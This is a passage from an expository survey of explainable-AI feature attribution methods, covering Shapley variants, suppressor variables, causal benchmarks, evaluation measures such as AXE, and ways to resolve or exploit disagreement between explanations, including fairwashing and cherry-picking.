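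A dishonest developer could exploit the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair.

Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that better data or extrapolation could reduce, but sees the fault in conditional values as one of principle. That argument is convincing if the explanation is meant to describe the model, because conditional values can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. It doesn't address the case of an auditor who wants to find proxies. According to Rozenfeld, Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for being "true to the model" and conditional values for being "true to the data".

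### Causal Shapley values

Neither version uses any knowledge of what causes what in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose one that does:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Here the $do$ applies to the real features, not just to the model's inputs, so setting one feature also changes whatever it causes. In one example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Setting the season can still change the prediction, because the season affects the temperature.

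Suppose the model adds 100 rentals per degree, and the average temperature is 10 °C over the year, 4 °C in winter and 15 °C in autumn. On a 13 °C day, the prediction is 300 above average in any season. If that day is in winter, setting the season first lowers the expected prediction by 600, and setting the temperature then raises it by 900. Setting the temperature first raises it by 300, and setting the season then changes nothing. Each feature's causal Shapley value is the average of its effects in these two orders.

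| Version | Winter day: season | Winter day: temperature | Autumn day: season | Autumn day: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | +300 | 0 | +300 |
| Causal, both orders | −300 | +600 | +250 | +50 |
| Causal, causes before effects | −600 | +900 | +500 | −200 |

Interventional values give the same explanation for both days, although 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues argue that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, which here depends on the season. They leave open whether to average over both orders or use only the one that follows the causal sequence, since different psychological theories of human judgement support each option.

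Conditional values would match the "both orders" row in this example, but only because the season causes the temperature. Suppose a model predicts hotel bookings from the season and ignores the temperature. Heating the air doesn't change the season, so causal Shapley values give temperature no credit, while conditional values give it some because temperature helps predict the season.

Causal Shapley values need at least a partial causal diagram, and a wrong diagram will produce wrong scores. The values also describe how a change in the world would affect the model's prediction, not the real outcome. If the model's estimate of how much the weather affects cyclists is wrong, an accurate causal Shapley value will reproduce the error.

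*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tested how well explainers recover the causal effects of features on a model's output. The researchers generated data from known causal equations, trained a linear model on it, and calculated how much the model's output would change if someone set one feature and the features it influences changed accordingly. For features with no causes of their own in the data, the paper's causal version of integrated gradients ranked the effects almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values came close. Ordinary integrated gradients and conditional SHAP did much worse.

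The causal methods had an advantage because the experimenters gave them the equations that defined the right answer. Ordinary integrated gradients measures only direct effects, so its low score here isn't evidence that it misdescribes the model. Michiels and colleagues say their method is not meant for debugging a model's behaviour.

Which method did better on real immune cells also depended on the question. The causal method was better at finding the genes that regulate the cells' response to a signalling protein, while ordinary integrated gradients was better at finding the genes whose activity had changed.

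### Suppressor variables

Carbohydrates in the diabetes example are a suppressor variable, useful only for cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a simpler case, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, in which $X_2$ is independent of the target $Y$. The best model is $x_1 + x_2$, which recovers $Y$ exactly. If $Y$ and $X_2$ are each 0 or 1, there are four equally likely cases:

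| $Y$ | $X_2$ | $X_1 = Y - X_2$ | Output $x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

$X_2$ alone is useless for predicting $Y$, since it is 1 in half the cases of each class. $X_1$ alone leaves two cases undecided, because it is 0 in one case from each class. With both features, the model is always right.

For the last case, where the input is $(0, 1)$ and the output is 1, common explainers give these scores:

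| Explainer | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, "off" = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All of them give some credit to $X_2$, and three give it all the credit. A counterfactual explanation would also involve $X_2$. If the model's decision changes at an output of 0.5, the nearest input on that boundary is $(-0.25, 0.75)$, and moving there changes both features equally.

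The deletion test, or pixel flipping, doesn't reveal a problem. Setting either $X_1$ or $X_2$ to zero in all four cases raises the model's average squared error from 0 to 0.5. By this test, the two features are equally important, and an explainer that gave $X_2$ no credit would look unfaithful.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a two-feature classification problem. The gradient, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and pixel flipping all give the suppressor some importance whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. In some settings, the suppressor's weight in the best linear model is more than twice that of the informative feature. An earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor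 variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021), tested explainers on artificial images and found that most couldn't distinguish informative pixels from suppressors.

Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One, called Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the four cases above, the covariance is 0.25 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. Pattern works because it scores one feature at a time and uses the data as well as the model.

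Martin and Haufe point out that considering one feature at a time has its own drawback, because it can miss features that are informative only in combination. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $Y = X_1 X_2$. Neither feature alone helps to predict $Y$, so both would score zero, even though together they determine $Y$.

The same data could also come from a different causal process. If $Y$ and $X_2$ are independent and $X_1 = Y X_2$, every combination of values has the same probability as before, but $X_2$ is now a suppressor that scrambles a measurement of $Y$. Because the data and the model are the same in both cases, no one can tell the two processes apart by analysing them.

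Martin and Haufe use a causal diagram. Their cc-Shapley values measure how much observing one feature reveals about the target after someone has intervened to set the other features. If a doctor has set a patient's glucose, the patient's carbohydrate intake reveals nothing about diabetes, so it gets a score of zero. When both features cause the target, both get credit. These scores describe the target rather than any particular model, so they couldn't show that a hospital's model was misusing carbohydrate intake.

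### The case against crediting suppressors

Haufe and colleagues base their argument on a requirement they call the statistical association property. An explainer has this property if every feature it gives a significant nonzero score is statistically associated with the target. They argue that explainers without it can't reliably serve the three main purposes people want explanations for.

The first purpose is diagnosing faults in a model. A doctor who sees that breakfast strongly affects a diabetes estimate may reject the model, even though it is the best one possible. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks on images. A model that uses a watermark as a shortcut to the label may fail on images without one, but one that uses it only to cancel noise may still work. Feature attributions alone can't distinguish these two models.

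The problem is most serious for protected attributes such as sex. Suppose $X_2$ is sex, $Y$ is a job applicant's ability, and $X_1$ is a test score that is one point too low for everyone with $X_2 = 1$. The model $x_1 + x_2$ corrects the unfair test, and its output is independent of sex. A regulator who saw a large importance score for sex and removed sex from the model would be left with $x_1$, which penalises the group with $X_2 = 1$.

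The second purpose is scientific discovery. A researcher might conclude that a highlighted gene or brain region is connected with a disease when the model only uses it to remove noise from another measurement. The last purpose is choosing what to change. Advising a loan applicant to "increase salary" can help change a bank's decision if the model responds to salary, but following the advice may not improve the applicant's ability to repay. In intensive care, acting on advice based only on what the model responds to could harm a patient.

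Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the association property is necessary but not sufficient. In the diabetes example, glucose satisfies it, but changing glucose doesn't change who has diabetes. They also extend their criticism to models that people can read directly, since the weights in $x_1 + x_2$ are visible but just as easy to misread.

### The case for crediting them

One reply is that the model uses $X_2$, so an accurate explanation has to report it. In the diabetes example, if a clerk entered 20 instead of 60 for the carbohydrates at breakfast, the model's estimate for the patient would rise from 3% to 96%. A hospital that relied on an explanation that scored carbohydrates at zero would have no reason to check that entry. Janzing and colleagues' argument supports this reply, because the number entered causes the model's output regardless of how breakfast affects diabetes.

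Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, and that most existing explainers are meant to identify these features. But they question what "using" a feature means when the output of $x_1 + x_2$ is statistically independent of $X_2$. Raising $X_2$ by 1 in the world would lower $X_1$ by 1 and leave the output unchanged, whereas raising only the input value $x_2$ by 1 would increase the output by 1.

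Both sides can agree on these facts, but they disagree about whether an explanation should describe the model's formula alone or the formula together with the process that produces its inputs. They also make different assumptions about readers. The score for $X_2$ is helpful if readers take a high score to mean "check this entry", but misleading if they take it to mean "this is connected with the disease". Haufe and colleagues' evidence for the second reading comes largely from the purposes given in XAI papers, such as helping doctors decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

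The reply is right that a nonzero score for a suppressor correctly describes the model, but Haufe and colleagues are also right that people can't draw conclusions about the data or the world from that score alone.

### Changing concepts in generated texts

If researchers build the process that generates the data, they can calculate causal effects and compare explanations with them. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) did this in *LIBERTy* for explanations of how concepts such as gender or work experience affect a language model's prediction from a text. They wrote causal equations for three tasks: predicting whether a nurse will experience workplace violence, detecting a disease from a forum post, and judging the quality of a job applicant.

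Each example starts with values for at least eight concepts. GPT-4o turns them into a text of about 300 words, using a template and a few invented details about the author. To find the effect of one concept, the researchers change its value, use the equations to update everything it causes, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template, details and random noise. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore change their education and work experience. The true effect is the difference between the predictions of the model being explained for the two texts.

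They explained five models with eight methods. Matching methods search existing texts for one that is similar to the original but has the new value of the concept, and compare the model's predictions for the two. The table gives averages for some of the methods. Error distance measures how far the explanation is from the true effect, and order-faithfulness is how often the explanation is right about which of two changes has the larger effect on the probability of a class. Guessing would be right about half the time.

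| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept values (ConVecs) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Language model rewrites the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

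Rewriting by a language model had done better than matching on CEBaB, an earlier benchmark in which people edited restaurant reviews to create the reference texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human edits well, but that these edits may not match what the causal process would have produced. The reversal shows how much the ranking depends on what counts as changing a concept. Matching also benefits from searching texts that the same process generated, which a user with real data may not have.

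The benchmark also shows that an attribute's effect on a model's prediction can be far from its effect on the outcome being predicted. In the job task, age had a true effect of 0.91 on the applicant's quality, but an effect of only 0.36 on GPT-4o's prediction. Toker and colleagues suspect that training after the initial stage made the model less sensitive to demographic details. But race affected GPT-4o's predictions of workplace violence more than it affected the outcome (0.72 against 0.48). An explanation of GPT-4o's predictions would therefore be wrong if it gave the true effects on the outcome instead.

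### Responsibility in Boolean formulae

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, use formulas built from true-or-false variables, for which a computer can work out the causes exactly. They score each variable by its degree of responsibility,

$$r = \frac{1}{k + 1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that somebody must change before changing this one alters the result. A variable that can never alter the result gets zero. In "false OR false", changing either variable makes the result true, so both have a responsibility of 1. In "true OR true", one variable has to become false before the other matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. An earlier benchmark had counted neither variable as relevant in "true OR true", because changing only one of them has no effect.

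They generated ten random formulas for each number of variables from three to ten and trained networks to reproduce them without error. They then measured how far the explainers' scores were from the true responsibilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The table gives the results for ten variables.

| Explainer | Only AND and OR | NOT and XOR allowed |
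|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Gradient | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Gradient times input | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX was likely to win because it is the researchers' own explainer and works by estimating responsibility. The Shapley methods may have ranked low partly because of sampling noise, since the experimenters ran the standard software with its default settings. But exact Shapley values would also lose points, because they divide credit differently from responsibility. For "$x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$)" with all three variables true, each variable has a responsibility of 1/2, or a third of the total. Shapley values with a baseline of false give $x_1$ two-thirds and the others one-sixth each, because $x_1$ can make the formula true on its own.

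Both divisions are correct by their own definitions. Responsibility measures how close a variable is to being decisive, while Shapley values divide a total among the variables. Even a benchmark with exact causal effects therefore depends on the choice of definition. The variables in its formulas are also independent of each other, so the benchmark can't test how explainers handle correlated features or suppressors.

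### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions to features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any one time. They trained two simple classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, then explained the classifiers with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input.

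One study measured causal effects by setting one internal feature at a time to zero or increasing it, then recording how far this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For the non-linear classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed moderately to strongly with one another, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the causal effects were much lower, at 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input. None of the three methods significantly predicted the direction of the effects.

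Agreement between explainers is therefore poor evidence that they have found the causes. But SHAP described how the classifiers used the features, while the interventions measured how GPT-2 used them, and the two may differ. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SHAP explained the classifiers badly. For the linear classifier, the SHAP values were exact, but their correlation with the size of the effects was only 0.26. A feature can be a good sign that a review is positive without having much influence on GPT-2's next word, just as glucose is a good sign of diabetes without causing it.

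In a second test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 pairs of sentences to add or remove an expression of sentiment, then checked whether the attributions identified the internal features whose activity had changed. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit added sentiment but only 0.52 when it removed a word. GPT-2's preference moved in the right direction in 77% of the removals, so these edits usually had an effect. They suggest that removing a word spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect.

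## Proposed ways to choose between conflicting explanations

Practitioners often use rules of thumb to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues called for principled measures to help practitioners recognise a reliable explanation. Researchers have since proposed one such measure, as well as ways to prevent conflicts, average them out or make use of them.

### Scoring explanations by what they predict

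Rawal and colleagues score an explanation by whether its top features are enough to guess the model's output. Their method, AXE, is for tabular data and has four steps:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest scores in the explanation of one input, ignoring signs.
2. Using only those features, find the $k$ most similar inputs in the dataset.
3. Guess the model's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours.
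4. Repeat for every input, each time with the features that its own explanation ranks highest, and report the share of correct guesses.

Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$, and the data form four clusters centred on $(2, 2)$, $(-2, 2)$, $(-2, -2)$ and $(2, -2)$. For an input at $(2, 2)$, if an explanation ranks $x_1$ first, the neighbours are points whose $x_1$ is also near 2. The model outputs 1 for all of them, so a guess of its output based on these neighbours is correct. If an explanation ranks $x_2$ first, the neighbours come from two clusters with different outputs, and the guess is no better than chance. A test that slightly alters the top feature would not distinguish the two explanations, because a small change to either feature leaves the output at 1.

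AXE follows three principles. A measure shouldn't rank the same explanation best for every input ("local contextualization") or for every model ("model relativism"). Its score shouldn't change when the model changes only on off-distribution inputs ("on-manifold evaluation"). The last principle rules out most deletion tests.

Rawal and colleagues use the first two principles to criticise benchmarks that treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. If the model is $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, the benchmark compares every explanation with $(0.7, 0.3)$, whatever the input. The six agreement measures also use only ranks and signs, so an explanation's score would stay the same if the coefficients were $(0.99, 0.01)$ or $(0.99, 0.98)$.

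The second complaint is about the agreement measures, and comparing the sizes of the scores would fix it. The first complaint is right only for some questions. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so its coefficients correctly describe the effect of small changes to any input. They don't describe how much each feature's difference from the average contributes to the output. For someone who is 1 unit above average on $x_1$ and 5 units above on $x_2$, the contributions are 0.7 and 1.5, so $x_2$ contributes more even though $x_1$ has the larger coefficient.

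### Detecting fairwashing

Fairwashing means making a discriminatory model look fair. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models, using three datasets about credit and crime. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but used Slack and colleagues' method to make a harmless feature appear most important in LIME or SHAP explanations. The researchers then wrote correct explanations that ranked the protected attribute first and false ones that ranked a harmless feature first.

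AXE scored the honest explanations higher than the false ones for all ten models. The honest explanations scored at least 0.955, and the false ones at most 0.765. A measure that changes the top-ranked input features failed to favour the honest explanations for three models, and one that changes the lowest-ranked features failed for seven.

These models suited AXE well because each relied on a single feature, and inputs that share that feature nearly always get the same output. A proxy would be harder to detect. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the two features are always equal. AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that names $x_2$, although the model does not use it. Similarly, an explanation that attributed a decision to an applicant's neighbourhood could score well even if the model used race, provided neighbourhood predicted race well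 enough. To tell which feature a model uses, researchers must run it on inputs where the two features differ, but the on-manifold principle excludes such inputs if they never occur in the data.

AXE also can't settle the conflict over the diabetes patient's body mass index, because SHAP and integrated gradients gave that feature opposite signs and AXE ignores signs. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0 for that prediction, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. SHAP beat integrated gradients by one neighbour out of five, and it would still score 1.0 if every sign in its explanation were reversed.

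Predictiveness is one of several ways to interpret faithfulness. A high AXE score supports the claim that people who resemble this patient in these features usually get the same output from the model. This helps users anticipate the model's output, which is the purpose Rawal and colleagues had in mind. The score doesn't support the claim that changing one of the features would change the output. Like a deletion test, AXE could favour an explainer designed to score well on it, such as one that searches for the features with the most informative neighbours.

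### Training a model so that its explainers agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues try to prevent conflicts by changing the model. Training normally minimises a task loss, which measures the model's prediction errors. They add a term that rewards agreement between two explainers, so that training minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bigl[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\bigr]$$

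Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the plain gradient and integrated gradients for the same input, $s$ is the correlation between their rankings and $p$ is the correlation between their scores. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ balances the two correlations. (Their printed formula has a plus sign before the second term, but minimising that would reduce agreement.)

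They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets. On California housing data with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and integrated gradients put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, the method reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Larger values of $\lambda$ increased agreement but reduced accuracy, though the networks still outperformed a linear model.

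Explainers could also agree because their explanations had become uninformative. To check this, the experimenters added random features with no predictive value and counted how often at least one appeared among an explanation's top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened for 11.8% of inputs after normal training and 9.1% after consensus training, compared with over 98% if the features were ranked at random. The explanations therefore still separated useful features from useless ones.

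The toy model suggests how the method works. Its explainers disagree because the $x_2^2$ term is curved. If training replaced that term with $2x_2$, the output at $(2, 2)$ would still be 10, but the gradient would be $(3, 2)$ and integrated gradients would give $(6, 4)$, so both would rank $x_1$ first. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their networks did become more linear as $\lambda$ rose. But linearity can't be the whole explanation, because a standard penalty on large weights made networks similarly linear and barely increased agreement.

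In the toy case, the conflict disappears because the model has changed. Raising $x_2$ from 2 to 2.1 used to add 0.41 to the output and now adds 0.2. Consensus training therefore doesn't help a patient who wants to know why an existing model gave its answer. It may suit a developer who hasn't yet chosen a model and can accept a small loss of accuracy, although no experiment has tested whether people judge such models better.

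Agreement also doesn't make an explanation correct. For the original toy model, integrated gradients, LIME and the Shapley calculation all give $(6, 4)$, but all three would mislead someone who wanted to know which feature has the larger effect when raised slightly. They agree because they all compare the input with zero. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explainers, adds that agreement doesn't mean a model is correct, fair or causally valid. For example, explainers would agree very closely on a linear model that penalises applicants for their race.

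### Averaging over explainers

Another option is to combine the conflicting explanations. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite three earlier proposals that aimed to make attributions more stable or to find what the explainers have in common. In 2024, Decker and colleagues proposed averaging explanations with weights chosen to improve robustness or faithfulness.

Averaging works well when the explanations are noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as ten runs of LIME with the same settings, but badly when they measure different things. The toy model's gradient is $(0.43, 0.57)$ and its integrated gradients are $(0.60, 0.40)$, both scaled to sum to 1. So $x_2$ has a third more effect than $x_1$ for small changes, while $x_1$ contributes 50% more than $x_2$ relative to zero. The average of the two explanations is $(0.51, 0.49)$, which suggests that the features matter about equally, and that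 is wrong on both measures.

Averaging works even less well when explainers give opposite signs. If one gives body mass index a score of 3 and another gives it −3, the average is zero, and a doctor would read that as "irrelevant" although both scores marked it as important. The average also depends on which explainers are included. Averaging the gradient, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion would rank $x_1$ first in the toy model simply because three of the four measure changes from zero. Choosing weights that maximise a faithfulness score avoids this arbitrariness, but the weights then depend on the test used to calculate that score.

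### Averaging over equally good models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, average over models instead. They study gradient boosting, which builds a model as a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree uses one of them almost arbitrarily. Later trees tend to reuse that feature, so SHAP assigns it most of the importance.

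DASH (diversified aggregation of SHAP) trains 200 models with different random settings, limiting each tree to 10% to 50% of the features. It keeps the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. Finally, it measures how much each feature's score varies between models.

Caraker and colleagues measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from repeated runs. The first column below shows results for artificial data with 50 features in ten groups, where features in the same group have a correlation of 0.9. The second shows results for a breast cancer dataset.

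| Method | Artificial data | Breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model of 30 | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.938 | – |
| Average over models retrained with new seeds | 0.977 | 0.862 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 0.925 |

On the artificial data, retraining with new random seeds and averaging did as well as the full procedure. Independent training therefore seems to provide most of the benefit. The very large model did worst because its trees all depend on earlier ones. DASH also scored well on accuracy, but the "correct" answer in that test gave equal credit to every feature in a group. Caraker and colleagues don't count this as independent evidence because DASH is designed to produce equal credit.

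Averaging feature importance over enough models can recover a real difference between two features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues recommend using at least $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true gap between the two features' importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If the gap is normally distributed across models, this keeps the chance of ranking the features in the wrong order to about 5%. It takes 11 models when $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, and 271 when $\Delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$. If there is no true gap, no number of models is enough, and the features should be reported as tied.

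An explanation averaged over several models may not describe the model that made the decision. Suppose a lender uses $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and an equally good model is $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$. The averaged explanation gives both features equal weight. But if a clerk enters $x_1$ one unit too high, the lender's output rises by 1.5, while the same mistake in $x_2$ raises it by only 0.5. An applicant deciding which entry to check needs an explanation of the lender's own model.

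The lender could avoid this mismatch by basing decisions on the average of the models' outputs. If all the models share the same background data, the average of their SHAP values equals the SHAP value of their average output. The averaged explanation is then faithful to the model in use, but the lender has to run up to 30 models for each applicant.

Averaging also hides how much the models differ. A feature that scores 1 in every model has the same average as one that scores 1.5 in half the models and 0.5 in the rest. DASH's last step measures this difference by dividing each feature's variation between models by its average importance. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes a related score for individual inputs, which measures how consistent the explanations are across models that make the same predictions. Both scores help identify explanations that depend on an arbitrary choice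 of model, but a consistent explanation can still be wrong for the reader's question.

### Stating the task first

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing explainers before deciding what the explanations are for. They want researchers who propose a new explainer to state who will use it and for what, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test the explainer with users in the intended setting.

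Their evidence includes a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different methods. When asked why they had chosen a method, 18 of the 34 cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said explanations had helped them at least moderately. People who found explainers useful may have been more willing to respond.

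They also had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. By its count, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined the goal of the explanation. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The 77% figure is convincing, but the 11% figure is less certain because the model's error rate was about the same size.

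Stating the task settles the conflict in the toy model. Each row of this table starts from the input $(2, 2)$, where the output is 10, and changes one feature at a time.

| Task | Result for $x_1$ | Result for $x_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the feature that adds more when raised by 0.1 | +0.30 | +0.41 | $x_2$ |
| Find the feature that removes more when set to zero | −6 | −4 | $x_1$ |
| Bring the output down to 9 with the smallest change | 0.33 | 0.27 | $x_2$ |
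| Bring the output down to 6 with the smallest change | 1.33 | 2 | $x_1$ |

The gradient ranks the features correctly for the first and third tasks, and integrated gradients ranks them correctly for the other two. The last two rows differ only in the target, so "find the smallest change that alters the decision" isn't a complete task until someone specifies the decision threshold. If the threshold is 7, the features tie, because lowering either by 1 is enough to change the decision.

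The table also makes both explainers unnecessary, since every number in it comes from running the model or solving its formula. Once the task is clear, a user can often query the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Attributions are still useful when there are too many features to test or the user doesn't yet know what to ask.

Some purposes of explanations are hard to turn into a calculation. Twenty of the 34 survey participants wanted explanations to increase trust, but no row of a table could show which feature does that. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual explanations for having a precise objective, which is to find the smallest feasible change that would alter a prediction. But counterfactual algorithms can produce different explanations because they use different definitions of "smallest".

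Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, because predictions measurably improved, while explainability has no such sign. This is a good argument for defining goals early, but it doesn't show that researchers will agree on the goals, and different tasks may need different explainers.

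### Showing people the disagreement

If different explanations answer different questions, a user might benefit from seeing more than one. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, trace the disagreement problem to underdetermination, meaning that the request for an explanation doesn't specify a single answer. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* cites a stronger claim by Bordt and colleagues, that there is generally no "true internal reason" for a model's decision.

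This defence applies only when the explanations answer different questions, not when they contradict each other on the same question or when an explainer is wrong. A person who sees two conflicting explanations also needs to know which question each one answers, or they may pick the more familiar one.

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested whether conflicting explanations make people less likely to follow a model's mistakes. They asked 178 online participants to decide whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A model gave its prediction for each review and was wrong on eight. One group saw only the prediction, and another also saw the words that LIME highlighted as supporting it. A third group saw this explanation plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words highlighted to support that. The last group saw the first model's highlighted words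 both for and against its prediction.

The group that saw the second model followed significantly fewer of the wrong predictions than the group with a single explanation ($p < 0.001$) or the group with both sides from one model ($p = 0.009$). Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. If it was really the same, the group that saw the second model also rejected one extra correct prediction for each extra wrong one. This group also reported the least trust in the model. On a task where the first model is usually right when the two models disagree, the same distrust could make people less accurate.

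The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the second explanation from that of the second prediction. No group saw the words "another model predicts" without an explanation, and that message alone might have made people more cautious. The experiment also used two models that reached different conclusions, so it didn't directly test the effect of showing SHAP and integrated gradients side by side for one prediction.

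Conflicting reasons may lower trust even when the predictions agree. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a study in which 15 experts in learning science considered cases where two human teaching assistants, or two separate models, both identified a student as struggling. All 15 accepted that the teaching assistants could reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Trust in the models fell sharply for a student whose two explanations differed a lot, while trust in the teaching assistants stayed the same. Lower trust is appropriate if the conflict reveals a real weakness, but a mistake if the explanations only answer different questions.

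*XALIGN* applies the idea to explainers of a single model. Its tool shows where they agree and disagree, and the paper treats a conflict as a reason to investigate further. That is sensible advice for a developer, who can run more tests, but a rejected loan applicant usually can't and has to rely on the company to decide what to show.

### Choosing the most convenient explanation

A company can exploit the variety of explanations without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* describes three ways to do this without changing the model or data: switch to another explainer, change the explainer's settings, or rerun a method that involves randomness until it gives a convenient result. Suppose an explainer omits sex in one run out of five. A company that runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one such explanation. A company might manipulate explanations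 in these ways to hide discrimination, avoid blame for a mistake or increase profit.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives a formal definition. The provider states which models and explainers it uses and how it ranks the resulting explanations. An explanation is cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's true criterion. In one example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan, and two of the changes that would have reversed the decision are:

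- an income of €28,000 and being a man
- an income of €26,000, a permanent job and being a year older

If the lender prefers explanations that change the fewest features, it should give the first explanation, which shows that the model's output depends on sex. But it can instead look at the options, choose the second, and then announce that it ranks explanations by distance. With each feature scaled from 0 to 1, the second is slightly closer to the applicant, at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. Distance is a standard criterion, so an auditor who sees only the final report has no reason to object.

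AXE wouldn't help here, because both explanations are true and neither ranks the features. The researchers also found that auditors could rarely detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure. Ordinary variation between methods and settings often affected the usual quality measures, such as distance and number of changes, more than deliberate selection did. The researchers therefore recommend using standard, reproducible procedures to prevent cherry-picking rather than relying on detecting it.

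Giving loan applicants several explanations would make it harder for a lender to hide one, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* cites an argument that applicants could benefit from this. But a lender that chooses which explanations to show can still leave out the one that mentions sex. To prevent this, the lender would have to fix the explainer, its settings, the random seed and the ranking rule before seeing any results. Even then, it could choose a rule that tends to hide sex, such as one that excludes every feature applicants can't change. That rule is reasonable for advising applicants on what to do next, but it would defeat a discrimination audit, so the auditor needs to set a separate rule.
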